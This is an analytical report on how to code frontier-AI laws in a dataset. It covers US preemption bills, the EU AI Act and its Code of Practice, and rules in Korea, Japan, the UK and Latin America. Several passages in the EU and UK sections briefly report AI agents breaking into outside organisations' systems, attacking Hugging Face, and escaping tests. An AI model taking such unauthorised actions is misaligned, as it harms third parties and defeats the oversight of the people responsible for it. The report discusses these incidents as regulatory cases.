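The best case for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and usually offers it nationwide, so one state's rule about training affects customers everywhere. In a 2025 model statute, Ball argues that a growing number of such rules would burden trade between states and be especially hard on start-ups and open-source projects. The statute would give Congress control over developers' duties and leave states free to regulate how people use AI, so a state could still punish fraud or discrimination involving a model without telling its developer how to train it.

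The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, also argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines", though they credit California, New York and Illinois with serious work. A federal law could also do more than the existing state laws. For example, none of the three states' laws gives officials an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model.

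Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the June draft would turn the current minimum set by states into a "federal ceiling". If the federal rules proved too weak, a state could not add to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. A commission of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups also objected.

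The three frontier laws have nearly the same definitions, and a company could meet all three incident deadlines by following the shortest, so the complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weak when applied to them. It is stronger against future laws such as California's proposed limits on computing power for self-improving AI, which would affect how a company develops models for the whole country.

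The timing of these provisions supports the opponents' case. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act delays preemption, so it would begin on enactment. Large developers would then have a year to publish the federal safety framework, and during that year there might be no state or federal law requiring them to have one. Under the June draft, states would lose their powers for three years in exchange for a federal framework duty that might last only two. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

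The July bill met some of the objections. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in an endorsement that Capitol Releases published. Americans for Responsible Innovation also considered it an improvement but still opposed overriding state safeguards. House plans reported in November would meet more of the objections by keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal rules. Federal law would then be a minimum, so a dataset should code such a provision differently from one that stops states from adding any rules of their own.

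### Coding a preemption clause by what it displaces

A yes-or-no column for preemption of state law would have "yes" for both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. A more useful comparison lists actual and proposed state duties and shows whether each text would preempt them. The table does this based on the wording of the two clauses, which a court might interpret differently.

| State duty | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
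|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced |
| Follow the published framework (same states) | Displaced | Unclear |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced |
| Report critical safety incidents (all three states) | Unclear for released models | Displaced |
| Protect employees who report dangers (California, Illinois) | Unclear | Not displaced |
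| Publish summaries of training data (California's AB 2013) | Displaced | Probably not displaced |
| Limit computing power for self-improving AI (proposed in California) | Displaced | Probably not displaced |
| Remind children that a chatbot is AI (California's SB 243) | Not displaced | Not displaced |

The June draft's test is whether a law regulates the development of models, and it exempts activities "upon or after" deployment. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that this line is hard to draw. A duty to report an accident with a released model concerns an event after deployment, but the duty falls on the developer, and the report might reveal a mistake in training.

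The FRONTIER Act would instead preempt state rules on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. State rules on other subjects would probably not be preempted. California could therefore keep its training-data law, unless the disclosures related to catastrophic risk. It might also be able to enact a proposed limit on computing power for self-improvement, but the monthly safety reports and independent checks in the same proposal would probably be preempted. A single state bill can therefore need several preemption codes.

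It is less clear whether the clause covers a duty to follow a published framework. The clause covers disclosure of a company's safety practices, but carrying out those practices is not disclosure, so a state might argue that it could still punish a company for breaking its public promises.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is also unclear about existing laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. "Enforce" suggests that the clause would displace existing laws, but "new" could mean that it would displace only later ones. If so, the entries marked "displaced" in the right-hand column would apply only to future laws, and Illinois could keep its audit. The dataset should quote the clause and mark its effect on existing laws as disputed.

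Summaries of the June draft show how easily coders could reach opposite answers. Trahan's office said that AB 2013 would be preempted but the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish between the two terms. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft "would not override" the frontier laws. But the clause would forbid states to "continue in effect" any law specifically regulating model development, which includes existing laws.

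The effect of preemption also depends on what replaces the state rule. If the June draft became law, a federal review would replace the Illinois audit and would also assess whether a company's framework is adequate. California's training-data law would be replaced only by a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models. A catalogue should therefore record, for each displaced duty, whether the federal replacement is stronger, weaker or missing, and when it starts.

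Under both texts, a state attorney general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. A catalogue needs a separate field for state enforcement, because a state that can no longer write rules for developers could still sue them.

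## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has had binding duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, five months before California's frontier law took effect. These duties are harder to code than those in the American laws because one duty can be spread across several documents. The AI Act states the duty, guidelines from the European Commission explain whom it covers, a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail, and technical standards may later replace the Code. Coders who read different documents can reach different answers about whether the EU requires outside evaluation of frontier models.

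### The parts of the Act and their dates

Most of the Act regulates AI systems, the products that people and companies use. It bans some practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools, and makes companies disclose certain uses of AI. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models themselves. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act by moving several dates and adding two bans.

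| Part of the Act | Original start date | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
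| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but they did not postpone the rules for models. The Omnibus amends none of Articles 51 to 55, which contain the main duties for models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it neither suspends nor defers them. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by the policy writer Anton Leicht that the Act has faltered and that the EU has repeatedly delayed its implementation. The high-risk rules have been delayed, but a dataset with one status for the whole Act would wrongly mark the model rules as delayed too.

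The Omnibus also weakened a duty while keeping it mandatory. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A catalogue field that records only whether a provision says "must", "should" or "may" would show no change.

Relying on stored copies of the Act is also risky. The text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) still refers to Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted. The record gives the enactment date as 13 March 2024, when the European Parliament had voted but the Council had not yet approved the Act. It also lists 32 governance strategies, all awaiting validation. Coders who need the current law can use Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's full text, and can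 check each change against the official version.

### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks it can perform. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

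The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no compute figure. The commonly quoted figure of 10^23 operations comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, where it serves only as an indication. A model trained with more than that is probably general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video, but not if it only transcribes speech. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents 10^23 as a threshold in the Act itself. A coder who copied that would record the Commission's interpretation as binding law.

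All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have four more. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Unlike the American laws, the definition sets no minimum number of casualties.

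A model can enter the upper tier in two ways:

- **By its capabilities.** A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception.
- **By designation.** The Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if it falls below 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, and it considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users.

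The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or Council objects within three months. So the EU doesn't need to pass a new law to cover efficient models that need less compute. The dataset's threshold field should read "presumption, open to challenge", with separate fields for designation and for who can change the number.

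This arrangement depends heavily on companies' honesty, since outsiders cannot easily measure how much compute went into a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and evaluation results.

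### What the Act requires of providers

Article 53 sets out providers' basic duties. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

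- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

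Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the broad risk duty, which covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. But the article doesn't specify a particular test, a maximum acceptable risk or a number of days for reporting incidents. CSIS explains that legislators left these details to a code because the technology was so new.

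Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. A record of the evaluation duty therefore needs two start dates, one for these models and one for later ones.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the Code with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

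Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework that defines risk tiers and the level of risk the company considers acceptable. It then tests each model against the framework, applies safeguards and sends the AI Office a report. The risks it must examine include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The American frontier laws do not cover manipulation.

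Companies can sign only part of the Code. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all three chapters, xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A dataset therefore needs a row for each combination of company and chapter, and each row needs a date because a company can join later or withdraw.

#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

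The Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines, which CSIS lists:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

CSIS also attributes the cybersecurity category to the Act, but Article 3(49) does not include it in the definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach that causes none of these is reportable only under the Code.

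The difference matters for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which apparently injured nobody. Under the Code, the attack would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. To require a report under the Act alone, the Commission would have to show one of the four listed harms. Earlier coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act.

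The EU regime has gaps too. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with SB 53 by Gomez and colleagues, who found that the EU regime has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

#### What signing changes

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act, but does not replace those duties. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta, for example, has not signed but must still evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU.

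Signing the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. The introduction to the Omnibus says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". If a company follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, regulators must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A coder should therefore label the Code and a future standard differently, even though both are voluntary.

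The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Legislators did not amend Article 55, which still refers to an "approved" code.

Another reference in the Omnibus seems to be a mistake. Its introduction cites Article 54(2) as the provision that lets providers rely on codes, but that paragraph is about companies' representatives in the EU. The correct reference is almost certainly Article 55(2). A program that linked documents by their cross-references would attach the Code to the wrong duty.

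### Enforcement up to December 2026

The model duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could even recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

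The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received them, according to the Spanish blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

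In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had further asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

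Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### The research exemption

Any case against the two companies will have to address Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

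The Act's text gives some support to both sides on whether Article 55 applies before a model is released. The article covers risks that stem from development, which would mean little if all laboratory work were exempt. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes, so a company could argue that it has no Article 55 duties yet for an unreleased model.

The exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so its effect may depend largely on release dates. It should not protect further tests of a model already on sale in the EU. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there. A coder should record the exemption in its own field and mark its effect on internal testing as disputed.

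The Omnibus adds articles that let the AI Office enter business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties in cases about AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model. The Commission's powers over the models themselves are in a different part of the Act. A record of the investigations should cite that part, because citing the new articles could overstate the Commission's powers. As of 6 December 2026, the record should read "information requests sent; no formal proceedings or fines found".

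### Does the EU require outside evaluation?

The table codes the evaluation duty separately for each document, along with the Commission's own power to test models.

| Layer | Who has to act | Must someone outside the company evaluate the model? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | No; the company's own staff can do it | Binding |
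| Commission guidelines | Nobody; they explain which models and companies the Act covers | Not their subject | Guidance |
| Code of Practice | Companies that signed the safety and security chapter | Yes, with two exceptions | Voluntary |
| Harmonised standards | Companies that choose to follow them | Unknown until someone publishes one | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity |
| Commission's power to evaluate | A provider whose model the Commission decides to examine | Yes, when the Commission uses the power | Binding, but not routine |

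The Code's exceptions to its outside evaluation requirement are quite broad. A company can skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Industry still objected that the requirement went further than the Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

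Industry is right that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. That justifies keeping the rule voluntary but not leaving it out of the Code, since a company that dislikes the rule can refuse to sign and offer the Commission another method. The second exception, for a shortage of evaluators, is harder to defend. The shortage may be real, but a company that starts looking too late could also benefit from the exception.

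The best short answer to the question is that the law does not require it, but signatories of the Code have promised it, with exceptions. A yes-or-no field can't record that answer. A coder would enter "no" after reading only the Act and "yes" after reading only the Code. Anyone who overlooks that signing the Code is optional could also mistake it for a mandatory rule, because it describes what signatories "will" do.

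The Commission's questions show why the dataset should record the Code's provisions as well as the Act's. Bot Mutiny quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the AI Office's requests covered "external evaluation". OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code's safety chapter, so the Commission can ask whether they have kept their promise on external evaluation. Meta made no such promise and would instead have to show that its own way of evaluating models is adequate.

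Each layer should have its own row, linked to the others by an identifier for the duty. An analyst can then filter for binding rules or look up what a particular company has agreed to do.

Another field should record what the outsider examines. Evaluators under the Code test the model, while the auditor in Illinois checks only compliance. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require providers to hire a compliance auditor. A table of audit laws should therefore list the Act as a confirmed absence, even if the Code's row has a "yes" for outside evaluation.

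## AI laws in other countries

Outside the United States and China, almost no government has a frontier developer to regulate, so most AI laws there have to deal with models that foreign companies have already trained. In an August 2026 mapping of the EU and nineteen countries and territories in this position, Schwab and colleagues found that they mostly regulate the same subjects, but that little of what they have written is binding.

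### Findings from twenty jurisdictions

The researchers looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 instruments. They count sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas in their summary, but fifteen in their conclusion. Taiwan probably explains the difference, because they list an evaluation provision for it in one table but write in the text that it has none.

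Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8, and the other sixteen jurisdictions have 21 in total. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments' provisions are becoming similar in form but differ in legal force.

To enforce an incident reporting duty, a regulator needs the law to specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. The mapping has 27 provisions that would fit the tag "incident reporting", but only three give both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Two of these are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

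The evaluation rules are similarly weak. Only six of the 136 are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Most specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

Of the 101 instruments, 42 define general-purpose AI or an equivalent such as generative AI. Only five of these are among the twenty binding instruments, and the other 37 are non-binding. Developers need a definition to know whether a rule applies to training a model or only to products built with it, but a ban on fake campaign videos can work without defining the underlying model.

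Schwab and colleagues caution that they built their framework partly from EU law, along with work by the OECD and the G7. The EU is the only jurisdiction whose general AI law is binding in all four areas, partly because that law helped define them. A binding Brazilian resolution also covers all four, but only for AI in the courts. To reduce the bias toward the EU, Schwab and colleagues used a broader test of systemic risk than the EU's and accepted definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI. Policies outside the four areas still don't count. For example, the results would omit a proposal in Brazil's AI bill, reported in The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*, to make developers pay for copyrighted works used to train commercial systems.

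The researchers also checked the effect of including twelve instruments that qualified only because they define a class such as generative AI. These instruments were disproportionately non-binding, so including them may have lowered the binding share a little. They held 12 percent of the provisions, and even if none of those provisions was binding, removing them would raise the share only from 22 to about 25 percent. The inclusion rule therefore doesn't explain the low share. The check can't show whether the choice of four areas favours the EU, because the areas stayed the same.

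### South Korea

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the mapping, apart from the EU, with binding risk duties that apply to developers across the whole economy. Its framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that supplies many of the details.

Korea's rules for the most powerful models apply to "high-performance AI". Under the decree, a system qualifies only if its training compute reached 10^26 operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights. California uses the same compute threshold, but a foundation model there counts as a frontier model based on compute alone. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's extra duties but not Korea's. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could also fall outside Korea's rules if it failed either of the other two tests.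 A dataset should therefore record whether a compute threshold is the only test, a presumption, or one of several conditions.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in the world met all three conditions. If so, the duty was in force but applied to nobody. Officials also described the rules as the world's first legal safety obligations for frontier AI. That claim is hard to accept, since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since the start of January 2026.

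The second strictly regulated category is "high-impact AI", which covers sensitive uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. The table shows the main duties for both categories and for generative AI. Its sources are DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* and the article-by-article account in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*.

| Article | Who has to act | Duty | Fine |
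|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Businesses offering generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses AI; label generated content | Up to 30 million won for not telling users; for labelling, only after ignoring an order |
| 32 | Businesses with high-performance AI | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents; send the results to the science ministry | Only after ignoring an order |
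| 33 | Businesses offering AI | Check in advance whether it is high-impact | None |
| 34 | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Only after ignoring an order |
| 35 | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | None |
| 36 | Foreign businesses above a size limit | Appoint a representative in Korea | Up to 30 million won |

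Thirty million won is about $20,300, roughly a fiftieth of New York's maximum for a first violation. The ministry can also order a business to stop or correct what it is doing. Public agencies must give priority to high-impact products whose makers have assessed the products' effects on rights, so a company that sells to the government has a commercial reason to do the assessment, even though Article 35 only requires it to make an effort.

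The decree sets the size threshold for Article 36. According to the US International Trade Administration, a foreign business may need a representative if it had total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. Because any one of these is enough, a company much smaller than a "large" American frontier developer can still have to appoint one.

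#### The grace period

While consulting on the decree, the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, according to MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. During the grace period, it will generally not investigate or fine businesses, though the International Trade Administration notes that there may be exceptions. The period will end in January 2027 at the earliest, and Jie reports that the government may extend it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the period "multi-year", though the ministry has committed only to at least one year. The article also quotes ministry documents that compare the period's effect to a regulatory moratorium.

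The right entry for Korea's Act is "in force, with fines generally deferred until at least January 2027", because the grace period is the ministry's policy and does not postpone the Act. Recording only "in force" would make Korea look stricter than it has been, and "not yet in force" would be legally wrong.

#### Who has to comply

In January the government described high-impact AI as fully automated and believed that no domestic service qualified. Given this and its view of high-performance AI, the rules on generative AI were the main part of the Act that applied to anyone.

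The Act's definition is broader than that description. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists judgments about employment and loans that significantly affect a person's rights, without requiring that a machine make the decision alone. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) covers a seminar where the lawyer Kang Ji-won said businesses still can't tell how much an AI score must influence a human decision before the system counts as high-impact.

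Kang also pointed out a possible gap in who counts as an AI business, since the Act covers those who "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own system to assess loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants about the system. Kang wanted the law to rule out that reading, but did not claim that the bank would be exempt. Until the law does so, the field for who bears the duty should quote the Act's wording and mark internal use as disputed.

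#### Incidents and outside evaluation

Article 32 requires businesses with high-performance AI to monitor and respond to incidents, but the Act and decree create no channel for reporting each serious incident. The only reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found in Korea is in guidelines for financial companies. Under these guidelines, companies should immediately report an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, even if it has not happened yet. Few other provisions in the sample cover a danger before it causes harm, but the guidelines are voluntary and apply only to the financial industry.

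A more detailed rule on Article 32 was still a draft in the summer of 2026. In a submission dated 24 August, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to delay the rule until work on revising the Act was complete. Schwab and colleagues thought the rule might close part of the reporting gap.

Korea also complicates their finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In their discussion of evaluation, they list Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. KLRI, the institute that publishes English versions of Korean laws, translates the article's heading as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Article 30 would contradict the finding if it required certification rather than supporting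 voluntary certification, so the Korean text is worth checking before relying on the finding.

#### One law under several names

The Act's English title ends with "Establishment of Trust" in CSET's translation, "Foundation for Trustworthiness" in the Future of Privacy Forum's account and "Foundation for Reliability" in DLA Piper's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) uses a shorter name. A program that matched records by title could count the Act as four laws, so the law number, 20676, is a safer identifier.

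A dataset built from the Act's original text would miss later changes. Law No. 21311 amended the Act in January 2026, and a further decree followed in July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the draft of the July decree widened the groups who count as disadvantaged in using AI, adding job seekers and farmers among others, and created a way to confirm which AI products get priority in public purchasing. Neither change affects frontier developers.

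In August the Korean government announced national AI ethics principles. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that experts see them as a broad statement of values. Article 27 of the Act provides for such principles, so a catalogue should link the two records, but it should not apply the Act's "binding" label to the principles.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

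Japan's parliament passed a national AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the Act includes no penalties, such as fines for developers.

Schwab and colleagues found 25 provisions in Japan, all of them in guidelines and a strategy. Even so, Japan is one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision in each of the four areas.

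Some of those guidelines may have more effect than their legal form suggests. Under the 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, suppliers must complete check sheets, and systems must be verified before release and after a major model update. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore it. An expert the researchers interviewed said Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the screening of telecommunications suppliers as an example.

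The claim comes from one anonymous interview, and the mapping did not measure compliance. This supports recording legal force and observed effect in separate fields, but not recoding Japanese guidelines as binding. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether AI companies change their practices after a ministry issues guidance.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, but it has twelve binding provisions that apply to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of them puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

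The UK government instead relies on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to get around their safeguards. It also measures how much more a user can do with a model than without it. The EU's Code of Practice is the only other instrument in the mapping that provides for that kind of test.

The Institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a developer change or withdraw one. Its tests can still uncover serious problems. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. The correct code for the UK is therefore "yes" for state evaluation and "no" for both a duty to submit a model and a power to act on the result.

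Canada has a similar arrangement, and an expert there told the researchers that its voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. Government testing without legal powers works only as long as the most important companies agree to take part. But it lets a government start testing without waiting for legislation, and learn which tests are useful before making any compulsory.

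### Bills in Brazil, Chile and Kenya

The most demanding texts outside the EU are mostly bills. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted general AI laws that would put mandatory duties on companies that provide AI. These countries have smaller AI industries than many of the governments that prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries tend to propose stricter rules, but their sample isn't enough to determine whether this is true.

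The researchers also describe the four bills as combining evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting for providers, but their own records support this only for Brazil. They found no reporting provision for Chile or Nigeria, and the only one they found for Kenya is a promise in its national strategy to create a reporting channel.

#### Brazil

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, in 2023. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. The Chamber's president agreed on a vote for 27 May 2026, but the vote didn't take place. On 21 August, TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported that the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur's opinion and that no vote was scheduled.

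The Chamber's approval might not finish the process. Under Brazil's constitution, only the executive can propose certain administrative structures, so the government sent a second bill in December 2025 to create the system that would oversee AI. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that legislators need to combine the two bills, and that PL 2338 must go back to the Senate if the Chamber changes it significantly. The duties in the Senate's text may therefore change.

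Official and catalogue records can both mislead about a bill's status. The Brazilian Senate's page for *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023) gives the status as "Tramitação encerrada" ("proceedings ended"). Proceedings ended in the Senate because the bill moved to the other chamber, but a program that translated the phrase could mark the bill as dead.

The OECD's catalogue entry *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026) correctly describes Brazil's proposed AI law as a bill and lists subjects such as risk classification, accountability and human oversight. Its summary doesn't specify who would have which duties, what would trigger them or what the penalties would be. A researcher studying incident reporting would have to read the bill itself, where Article 42 leaves the deadline to a regulator.

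Counting bills would not show how close Brazil is to passing an AI law either. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes two more AI bills that members filed within two days in February. They added to Brazil's total without bringing PL 2338 closer to a vote.

Brazil has more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the mapping except the EU. They come from criminal law, an election authority's rules on synthetic campaign material, and a resolution on AI in the courts. The court resolution requires a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event, and allows corrective orders if nobody reports it. None of these rules requires developers to assess their models' risks or report incidents.

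#### Chile and Kenya

Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024. Four of its provisions would require providers or deployers to evaluate AI. The bill was still in committee when the mapping closed on 30 July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. One described the government's replacement text as closely modelled on the EU AI Act, and recalled that academics, companies and civil society groups had opposed it at public hearings. Both noted that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

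Chile would still have some influence over AI companies if the bill failed. According to one expert, the national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The mapping's four areas do not include chatbot disclosure, so this apparent success does not appear in Chile's results.

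Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026, dates from February and was in committee at the end of July. It would require providers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit AI auditors, and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The commissioner would be one of very few AI-specific bodies in the sample with such powers. Because the office doesn't exist yet, a dataset should list it as proposed and exclude it from any count of regulators.

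### What "has an AI law: yes" leaves out

The table compares a yes-or-no field for these six countries with two more specific questions. The provision counts come from the mapping and are correct to 30 July 2026.

| Country | National AI statute? | Binding provisions on general-purpose AI | Must developers of general-purpose models assess risks? |
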